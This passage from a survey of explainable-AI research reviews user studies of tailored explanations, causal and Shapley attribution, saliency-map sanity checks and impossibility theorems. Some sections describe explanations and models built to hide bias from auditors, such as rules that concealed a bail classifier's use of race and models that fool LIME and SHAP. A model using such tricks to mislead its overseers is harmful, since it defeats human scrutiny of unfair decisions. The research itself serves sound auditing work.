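### Understanding the text and predicting the model

A person's own writing may be a better guide. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested this with 122 participants. They first wrote about four everyday choices, such as a mobile-phone plan, and a program estimated which kinds of information each person emphasised. In the main test, they read six-sentence recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a workshop and a concert. The sentences for each event were always the same, but a different method determined the order each time. Participants then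 answered two questions about each event after the text had disappeared:

| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The participant's own earlier writing | 86.5% |
| Another participant's earlier writing | 66.0% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% |
| A language model's choice, given the participant's profile and the text | 73.0% |

These are large differences for a change in sentence order. The same rule worked much less well when it used another participant's profile, so the benefit seems to come from the match with the reader. Some of the benefit may be better memory rather than better understanding, since participants could not look back at the text. The order had no reliable effect on whether they accepted the recommendation.

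The sentences described the event, including its price and how to get there, but didn't explain how a recommender had chosen it. A participant could answer every question correctly without learning anything about a model.

Researchers can test that kind of knowledge by asking participants to predict a model's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with saliency maps. Participants studied images along with a classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its decisions. One classifier had been trained on biased images to tell huskies from wolves, so people who relied on their knowledge of the animals would predict its decisions badly. A control group saw heatmaps that highlighted visually striking parts of each image but contained no information about the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who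 saw no explanation, so a reasonable-looking heatmap can do harm even if nobody intends to mislead.

There is less evidence on whether concepts work better than saliency maps. In the user study for *ConEx* (2026), a method that adds concepts to saliency maps, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. They also said which candidates they recognised and described those in a word or two. These tasks measure whether people can identify the concepts and agree on what they are, but not whether they can predict the model's outputs. Ratings of which format people prefer don't measure that either. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite two earlier studies that tested people on finding biases or predicting outputs, and report that concept explanations did poorly in them.

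### More agreement without better decisions

Furby and colleagues ran experiments with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the final answer. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin photographs with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. Separately, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model that was about 99% or 81% accurate. Some lay participants saw only the advice. Others also saw concepts, such as the total value of their cards, and some of those participants could correct the concepts with sliders, with or without saliency maps.

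The concepts increased participants' agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and some of the additional trust was misplaced. Seven of the 12 dermatology participants used the sliders, compared with 23 of the 52 lay people who had them, but this difference is weak evidence about expertise because the groups did different tasks. Furby and colleagues did not show saliency maps without concepts, so their results can't show which format is better.

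Untailored explanations often have the same effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose significantly. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by always following it.

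Small improvements can also be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which is how often people follow correct advice and override wrong advice. Explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. According to the paper, this is not evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, appropriate reliance rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, even though people are no better at telling the two apart.

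*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews user studies in which explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing the model's confidence. A tailored explanation should therefore have to do better than showing confidence, not just better than no help.

Even when explanations improve performance, people may not like them more. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study using business process predictions, counterfactuals helped participants perform the task but did worse on satisfaction and simplicity. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebic ones, which look like explanations but add no information. In the final test, the average error was 2.52 with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic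 ones and 2.87 with none, yet the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice section.

### Hiding what readers consider irrelevant

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most encouraging evidence for tailored explanations in decision-making. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the help of a model's prediction and highlighted words. In the tailored version, a second model predicted which words people would consider relevant and greyed out the others, such as "this" and "to".

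In a study of 118 people, those who received tailored explanations began by giving their own views on ten reviews. They reported understanding the model better and finding it more useful, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and most mistakes came from two of them, so the accuracy result is hard to interpret.

A study with 161 people used the majority view of earlier participants instead. On randomly chosen reviews, with about 40 people in each group, tailoring raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. It also reduced how often participants followed the model's wrong predictions, from 44.4% to 31.5%.

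The model was wrong on half of these reviews, compared with about a fifth normally. If people behaved the same way at the normal error rate, accuracy would rise from about 86.0% to 89.8%. That improvement would still be worthwhile, though roughly half the size of the one in the experiment. The explanations that worked reflected what a group considered relevant, so the result doesn't show that fitting them to an individual adds any benefit.

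When the model was wrong, tailoring raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%, which explains the improvement. Showing readers more evidence for the right answer can help them judge a review, but it can also make the model's faults harder to find. If the model really treated "this" as a negative word, someone trying to fix the model needs to know that, and the tailored explanation makes it less visible.

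### When agreement hides a fault

The main objection to tailored explanations is that agreement with the reader's beliefs can conceal a model's errors. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, did this deliberately. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and then searched for a set of if–then rules R to explain it:

$$\max_R\ \sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i f_i(R)+\lambda_6\,\mathrm{coverdesired}(R)$$

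The functions f₁ to f₄ reward rules that are easy to read, and f₅ rewards fidelity to the classifier. Experts expect certain features, such as earlier failures to appear in court, and the last term counts how many of these occur in the rules. The λs set the weight of each term. The search excluded any rule that included race or gender.

Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation as when they saw the classifier's actual rules. Their trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in what they saw.

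A fidelity check might not have exposed the problem, because rules about features that correlate strongly with race can reproduce decisions that depend on race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a classifier on every case and still mislead people about whether to trust the classifier. The clinic's surrogate that described the score using only weight was visibly inaccurate, but if weight and glucose had been more strongly correlated, it could have been just as misleading with almost perfect fidelity.

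Their search is similar in form to the framework that Jeyasothy and colleagues proposed, which favors explanations compatible with the user's knowledge. A developer who only wants to make explanations familiar could therefore hide a fault by accident. The experiment shows how persuasive such an explanation can be, but not how often methods that aren't designed to mislead produce one.

### Confirmation bias and over-reliance

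Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes how it could affect people who use AI to diagnose themselves. A person who suspects an illness may become more confident if the AI's diagnosis matches that suspicion, and may discount the diagnosis if it doesn't.

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested for this bias directly, giving participants explanations of a claim's content, its social context, or both. When the two parts of a combined explanation conflicted, participants still found it useful, although it did not improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected that people were relying on whichever part agreed with them. If so, these participants should have revised fewer answers and become more confident in their original choices than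 people who saw other explanations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, because participants tended to keep their first answers whatever explanation they saw.

Over-reliance, where people follow an AI when it is wrong, is better documented. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which explanations in ordinary language increased over-reliance because people believed plausible text without checking the reasoning. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, which would tailor them to the user's current attitude rather than their expertise.

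People with AI experience seem less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but also less likely to accept correct ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled 32.3% of participants with AI experience who had started with the right answer, and 40.2% of those without. When their own answer was wrong, participants with experience accepted 47.1% of correct suggestions, compared with 51.0% for those without. Experienced participants were less willing to change their minds in general, and only slightly better at changing them in the right cases.

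Giving people the evidence may work better than giving them a more convincing explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying more on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, so people who already distrusted the AI may have turned to the evidence. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people disagreed with incorrect predictions more often when they had 25 seconds instead of 10.

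### Explaining what the reader has missed

A system can also use knowledge about its readers to tell them something new, by favouring unfamiliar features over familiar ones in its search. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, went further and predicted the mistake a reader was likely to make.

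Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, abilities and preferences. The researchers trained one scoring model on a kinesiology expert's choices and another on lay people's choices. The lay model supplied a likely wrong answer, and the explanation covered only the differences between that answer and the AI's recommendation:

$$\Delta = w\circ g(x,y_{\mathrm{AI}})-w\circ g(x,y_{\mathrm{human}})$$

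Here x is the fictional person, y is an exercise, and g measures how well the exercise fits the person on each aspect. The weights w come from the expert's choices, and ∘ multiplies each aspect by its weight. Suppose someone wants to improve heart fitness but prefers to exercise indoors, and the weights are 2 for the goal and 1 for the preference. If jogging outdoors scores (1, 0) and pilates scores (0, 1), then Δ = (2, −1). The explanation should be that jogging is better for the goal and pilates fits the preference. A language model then turned these differences into sentences and added facts the reader might need, such as why jogging helps the heart.

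Participants made five choices on their own, 14 with one type of assistance, and five more on their own. The last five measured what they had learned, and the researchers adjusted these results for performance on the first five:

| Assistance during the 14 choices | Correct choices afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% |
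| Comparison with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Comparison with a predicted mistake | 47% |

Explanations that compared the AI's choice with a predicted mistake did significantly better than explanations that only gave reasons for the choice. Their advantage over comparisons with a random exercise was less certain (p = 0.09), so part of the benefit may come from seeing any comparison. The researchers removed participants with near-random accuracy from the groups with AI but not from the group without it. This may exaggerate the benefit over no assistance, but it matters less when comparing types of explanation. Learning was unrelated to how competent participants felt, so asking them whether the explanations had helped would not have shown whether they had learned.

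The predicted mistake came from a model of the average lay person, so this evidence, like that from the film reviews, supports tailoring to a group. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that models of individuals could do better, since people's choices varied a lot. The benefits were also uneven. Participants who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking got 52% right after comparison with a predicted mistake, while those who scored low got 42%.

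None of this helped people catch the AI's errors. Participants followed 58% of its wrong recommendations, whether they saw its reasons alone or a comparison with a predicted mistake. When the AI was wrong, participants across the groups with AI chose correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who faced the same choices without it.

The design made the AI's errors especially hard to catch. When the AI was wrong, the reader's predicted choice of exercise was also wrong, and usually worse, so the explanation never pointed to the correct answer. The experiment therefore did not test cases where the reader's likely answer is right and the AI's is wrong, which is when flagging a disagreement would be most useful.

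Participants who saw a comparison with their own answer came closest to having disagreements flagged. They followed wrong recommendations just as often (59%) and felt less competent than the other groups with AI. Buçinca and colleagues think these explanations were persuasive because they gave direct arguments against the participant's choice. A system could instead point out the disagreement without favoring either answer, as TCAV's results showed where the eye-disease network differed from medical knowledge.

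Lai and colleagues suggest another version of this idea in their framework, where a system can select features because they are abnormal as well as because people consider them relevant. Selecting abnormal features would highlight the word "this" as a strange reason to call a review negative. Their experiments tested only selection by relevance.

### Why agreement with experts is a weak check

Researchers often judge their explanations by whether they agree with experts. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners for *Position*, a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research. Of the respondents, 46.5% had compared their explanations with expert knowledge to evaluate whether they were correct, as had 44.1% of the 34 who used post-hoc methods. A further 11.6% of all respondents had not evaluated correctness, but expected their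 explanations to be correct because they matched their expectations. Only 16.3% had run a user study.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge measures how plausible it is, rather than how faithful it is to the network, because an expert on a disease usually does not know what a particular network has learned. Suppose a skin-cancer network relies on coloured patches beside the lesions. A dermatologist would reject a faithful saliency map, which would highlight the patches, and accept an unfaithful one that highlighted the lesions. The dermatologist's opinion becomes useful once other tests have shown that the map is faithful, because a strange map then indicates a fault in the network.

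Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. User studies are more common in human–computer interaction research, which the survey did not cover. The classification is approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

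### The right to an explanation

Only 9.3% of the survey's respondents gave compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations, but the European Union's AI Act makes compliance a practical concern for many organisations that use AI. Article 86 applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

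The article doesn't prescribe an explanation method or a test of whether the person has understood. Under the text adopted in 2024, the right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. The right only covers such systems, so a postponement could also delay the right's practical effect.

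## What attribution scores measure, and when they are causal

A trained model is a causal system, because its inputs produce its output. Anyone who can run the model can set the inputs to any values and see what happens, which medical researchers can rarely do with patients. The common criticism that attribution scores reflect only correlation is therefore wrong as a general claim. Khademi and Honavar (2020), for example, write in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* that existing methods mainly look at how a model's inputs correlate with its outputs.

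Fiddler's *Causality in Model Explanations and in the Real World*, a company blog post, describes a credit model that uses an applicant's zip code and ignores income. Because the two are correlated, income would seem to predict the model's output in data on past applicants. But rerunning the model with only the zip code changed gives a different output, while rerunning it with only the income changed does not. The zip code is therefore a cause of the model's output, whether or not it affects repayment.

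### Observing a feature and setting it

The clinic's risk score averages 0 across all patients. Suppose a doctor learns only that a patient's glucose is 1. Glucose and weight have a correlation of 0.5, so patients like this have an average weight of 0.5, and their expected score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Now suppose a technician takes patients at random and types 1 into the glucose field for each of them. Their average weight is still 0, so the expected score is only 0.6:

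$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_3=1]=0.8,\qquad \mathbb{E}[f\mid do(x_3=1)]=0.6$$

The 0.2 difference is due to weight. High glucose is evidence of high weight, and the model uses weight too. An attribution based on the 0.8 would include part of weight's effect in glucose's score, while one based on the 0.6 measures how the glucose input affects the output.

### The average causal effect of an input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, base an attribution on setting inputs. They treat the network as a structural causal model in which each layer's equations take the previous layer's values as causes. Substituting the equations into one another leaves a single equation from the inputs to the output y. The score for input i at the value α is then

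$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)]-\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbb{E}[y\mid do(x_i=t)]\,dt$$

where a and b are the lowest and highest values of the input. The first term is the average output when every example in the data has x_i set to α and keeps its other values. The second is the baseline, the same quantity averaged over the input's whole range. Running all the data for every value would be slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the averages from the network's derivatives and the covariances of the inputs.

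If glucose ranges from −3 to 3, the baseline is 0 and the patient's scores are 0 for exercise, 0.4 for weight and 0.6 for glucose. If glucose ranges from −2 to 4, its baseline is 0.6 and its score falls to 0. As with integrated gradients, the score is an effect relative to a baseline that someone must choose.

The method assumes that the inputs do not cause one another, though they may have common causes. This is reasonable for pixels, since changing one pixel leaves its neighbours unchanged. The assumption fails for networks that feed each output back in as the next input, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun these networks after each intervention.

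In one test, they trained a small network to classify long sequences in which only the first three numbers determined the correct label. Integrated gradients assigned importance to all three, while the causal scores assigned none to the third. The network had in fact learned to ignore the third number, since replacing it with noise in a million test sequences changed no predictions. The test gives less support to the causal scores for the other two numbers. Noise in the first changed 1,956 predictions and noise in the second changed only 9, yet in the example they show, the second has the higher causal score.

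Averaging over the other inputs can also hide a feature's importance. If a model multiplies two features that both average zero, the average causal effect of each is zero at every value, although the output depends entirely on them. Integrated gradients instead gives a feature a score that varies with the other inputs, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues see as a flaw. For the product a·b with baseline (2, 2), it gives a = 3 a score of about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. This difference is informative for someone explaining a single prediction, because adding 1 to a raises the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

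LIME is interventional, although it has also been criticised because regression learns correlations. It chooses at random which parts of the input to remove, much as a medical trial assigns treatments at random, so the correlations it finds in the altered copies come from effects on the model's output. A linear formula may still summarise those effects badly. Gradient saliency is interventional too, since a partial derivative measures the effect of slightly changing one input while the others stay fixed.

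Khademi and Honavar estimate average causal effects from a record of a model's inputs and outputs, using statistical methods designed for medical and social data. Those methods assume that the record includes every confounder, which researchers usually can't verify. The assumption is easy to meet for a model, because only its inputs affect its output. Strongly correlated inputs would still make the estimates unreliable, because one would rarely vary without the other in the record. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the inputs directly.

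### Two kinds of Shapley value

SHAP can be on either side of the divide. Its formula needs v(S), the expected output when only the features in the group S are known, and "known" can mean observed or set. If the noise in the clinic's equations is normally distributed, the two meanings give these values for the patient:

| Known features | v(S), values set | v(S), values observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
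| Exercise | 0 | 0.56 |
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Glucose | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Exercise and weight | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Exercise and glucose | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Weight and glucose | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Putting each column into the Shapley formula gives two sets of scores:

| Shapley values | Exercise | Weight | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (values set) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Conditional (values observed) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

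The conditional version gives exercise a score of 0.22 even though the model never uses it. The three features can join the group in six orders. Exercise comes first in two of them and adds 0.56 each time. In one order it joins right after glucose and adds 0.17, because it is further evidence about weight. In the other three, weight is already known and exercise adds nothing. The average is (2 × 0.56 + 0.17) / 6, or about 0.22.

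Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their software approximated it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to make the approximation more accurate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this was a mistake because the marginal version is the correct one. Their example is a model f(x1, x2) = x1 with two binary features that are always equal. When both are 1, the marginal Shapley value of x2 is 0, but the conditional value is 0.25, even though x2 has no effect on the output.

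Their argument depends on separating the real features of a person or object from the numbers someone enters into the model. Normally the two are equal, but an intervention can change the entered number and leave the person alone. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, so for any group of inputs S,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

Y is the model's output, and X_S̄ stands for the inputs outside S. The right-hand side is the marginal v(S). No causal graph of the real features is needed, because the only causal claim is that the inputs produce the output.

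Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which the marginal scores had smaller errors. The experiments add little to the argument because the correct answer in them, each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

### Typing a value and changing a body

Typing a number into the model is different from changing the patient. For each of the patient's values, the expected risk score is:

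| Value | Observed in a patient | Typed into the model | Set in the patient's body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise = −1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Weight = 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Glucose = 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Higher weight raises blood glucose, so raising a patient's actual weight to 1 also raises their expected glucose to 0.5, and the score rises to 0.70. Typing a weight of 1 into the model leaves glucose unchanged. For glucose, typing a new value and changing it in the body give the same result, because glucose affects neither of the other features in the clinic's equations. Marginal Shapley values therefore show the effects of real changes to the features only if no feature causes another.

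Correlation alone does not invalidate this reading. If a steroid fully explained the link between weight and glucose, as in the earlier example, typing in a weight of 1 and setting the weight to 1 in the body would both give 0.40, while observing a weight of 1 would still give 0.70.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds scores from the last column, which requires a causal graph. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that those scores drop the distinction between real features and model inputs. A zero score for exercise is correct in one column and wrong in another, so it means little unless the reader knows how the method defined v. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about zero scores and adds another definition, in which v measures the model's prediction error.

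### Explaining the model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue that the right version depends on whether the user wants to understand a particular model or the data behind it, so the marginal version is not always right.

Their example for the marginal version is a model that predicts loan defaults. For each kind of Shapley value, they ranked each applicant's features, then changed up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted odds of default fell far more with the marginal ranking. This was predictable because the model was linear on the scale they measured, so moving a feature to its average changes the output by exactly that feature's marginal score. An applicant who asks how the bank's formula treated them should still get the marginal version, but the experiment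 does not test whether changes in the applicant's life would have the same effect.

One experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and ignore the rest. If it picks the wrong gene, marginal scores give the correct one no credit. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group, and they recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did at every position in the ranking.

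That is useful for deciding which genes to test in a laboratory, but it doesn't make the scores causal, because a gene with no effect on the response also gets credit if it correlates with one that has an effect. If the clinic recorded trouser size, conditional scores would give it credit for the risk score, even though buying smaller trousers wouldn't lower a patient's score. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal scores recovered more true genes when they replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a model that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional scores.

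Conditional scores also depend on which features are on the list. If exercise were left off, the patient's scores would be 0.45 for weight and 0.55 for glucose, instead of 0.30 and 0.49. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in a model that predicted deaths from health survey data without using body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received a substantial score and the other features' scores fell. They suggest adding features in this way could expose a model that relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature such as race, though they acknowledge an ordinary correlation analysis can do that too.

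The marginal version has a different weakness. It runs the model on unrealistic inputs, because it combines some of one patient's values with some of another's. If the clinic also recorded waist size, some combinations would pair a very heavy patient's weight with a slim patient's waist. The model wasn't trained on such patients, so its output could be almost anything, and that output still affects the scores. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

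Correlated features can make even a faithful ranking unstable. Suppose weight and waist size are nearly interchangeable. One training run may produce a model that relies on weight, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on waist size. A faithful ranking puts first whichever feature the model relies on, so it changes between these models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in this situation. A patient could therefore get a different main reason for their risk score after a routine update, even if the score hardly changed.

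### Checking that a saliency map depends on the model

So far we have assumed that the method's output depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. If a map looks the same after these changes, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

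Plain gradients changed in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With random weights, the signed scores from integrated gradients no longer correlated with the originals, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. The method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible.

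Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task confounds the weight test. The task determines which images the researchers use and what the trained network learns. If a photograph contains a single centred object, a random network's map may highlight it because there is little else to highlight, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method depended on the network.

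They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one would differ. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed on tasks like this.

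Yona and Greenfeld's reply shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the network. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, where most people would use the method and the original test found almost no change. They also relied on example images rather than measurements, and did not repeat the shuffled-label test. They seem right in their broader conclusion that the checks may be too weak to choose between methods. Sarpong and Commey likewise note that a method can pass both checks and still be useless for the task.

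### Looking for unknown shortcuts

*Feature salience* (2026) questions the evidence from the watermark in the horse photographs, probably the best-known success of saliency maps. It argues that a feature's visual salience drives attributions more than its usefulness for the task. If so, a map might highlight a watermark even if the watermark doesn't help the network recognise horses.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps on networks with planted shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

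They then scored how similar the maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal, with 1 being a perfect match. For hand X-rays with a tag, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, and still 0.46 to 0.61 when it ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

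A user who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. On such images, three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for faulty and normal networks, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. This difference would be little help in practice, because a user with only the faulty network has no normal network to compare it with.

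In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a saliency map, TCAV scores or a list of influential training images. So the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 with TCAV scores but stayed at 3 with the other explanations. TCAV had an advantage because it directly tests a concept that someone has named.

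*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Newer methods combine many maps instead of asking a person to inspect them one by one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports detecting shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks and uses statistical tests to compare how different models rank the blocks across a whole dataset. Adding a suspected shortcut to other images and running the network tests it much more directly than looking at more maps.

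### Different models with the same score

A method can depend on the model and set inputs instead of observing them, yet still fail to show something as simple as whether lower glucose would reduce the risk score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

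The reason is easiest to see in a model h that uses only glucose. The two conditions then leave just one possible score:

$$\phi = h(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[h(X)]$$

Here x is the patient's glucose and μ is the baseline distribution. The formula uses the model's output at x and its average output over the baseline, but not its outputs just above or below x. Three models illustrate the problem. Each consists of straight lines between the points shown. In all three, the patient's glucose is 1 and the baseline is an average patient with glucose 0.

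| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score for glucose | Effect of slightly lower glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Lowers the output |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Raises the output |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | Lowers the output |

Models A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways. Models A and C behave identically near the patient, but C's score is zero. The general proof uses the same approach for any behaviour near x and any desired score. It keeps the model fixed near x and changes its behaviour farther from x until the average over the baseline gives that score.

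Now take any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, and any rule for deciding between them from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{specificity}+\mathrm{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the model has one behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the model has the other. Deciding by coin toss also gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1.

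The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around x, with some baseline values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the bent functions. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models aren't, so a user who knows that the clinic's formula is linear can work out its behaviour from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties in the theorem, which is why it applies to them. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as a proof that no method can have a short list of desirable properties at once, which is a different claim.

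A worst-case theorem does not show how often real networks behave like model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to infer how increasing a feature would affect the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Inferences from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on individual pixels.

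Part of this poor performance comes from taking a high score to mean that increasing the feature raises the output. In the clinic's model, a patient with a glucose of −1 has a SHAP score of −0.6 for glucose, yet raising that patient's glucose raises the risk score. Reading the sign this way gives the wrong direction for about half of all patients, even though the model is linear. This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value can then be below the baseline. The experiments are good evidence against this common reading of the scores, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no useful information.

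The gradient at glucose 1 would distinguish model B from the other two, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients work for small enough changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether an output depends on ten pixels that contain a watermark. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of more than 1% over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical only for a specific question about a few features.

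### Three causal claims

Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims they have seen in published applied work: that a feature caused the prediction, that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They write that no standard attribution supports any of these claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

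This is too strict for claims about the model, which anyone can check by running it. Replacing the flagged patient's glucose with the average lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.4 and removes the flag. Replacing the patient's weight instead lowers the score to 0.6, and the flag remains. It is therefore reasonable to say that the high glucose input caused the flag, without assuming anything about the patient's body.

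The claim about one-unit changes is also about the model, but it is usually false. This patient's glucose score of 0.6 equals the effect of one unit only because the patient is one unit above the average. A patient two units above the average would have a score of 1.2, and one more unit would still add 0.6.

No number of runs can establish which feature matters more for diabetes itself. Even the features' ranking by effect on the risk score can differ when the change happens in the patient's body. Glucose has a higher attribution than weight, 0.6 against 0.4. But raising a patient's weight by one unit raises the score by 0.7, because glucose rises too, while raising glucose by one unit raises the score by 0.6.

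## Attribution with a known causal graph

The clinic's marginal scores ignore the links between features, and its conditional scores use correlations, which have no direction. Direction can change which feature deserves the credit. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of two identical videos on an online platform, one an unauthorised copy of the other. Data alone can't separate two features that always match, but anyone who knows which video came first would give all the credit to its creator. A causal graph supplies this kind of knowledge.

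### Letting causes join first

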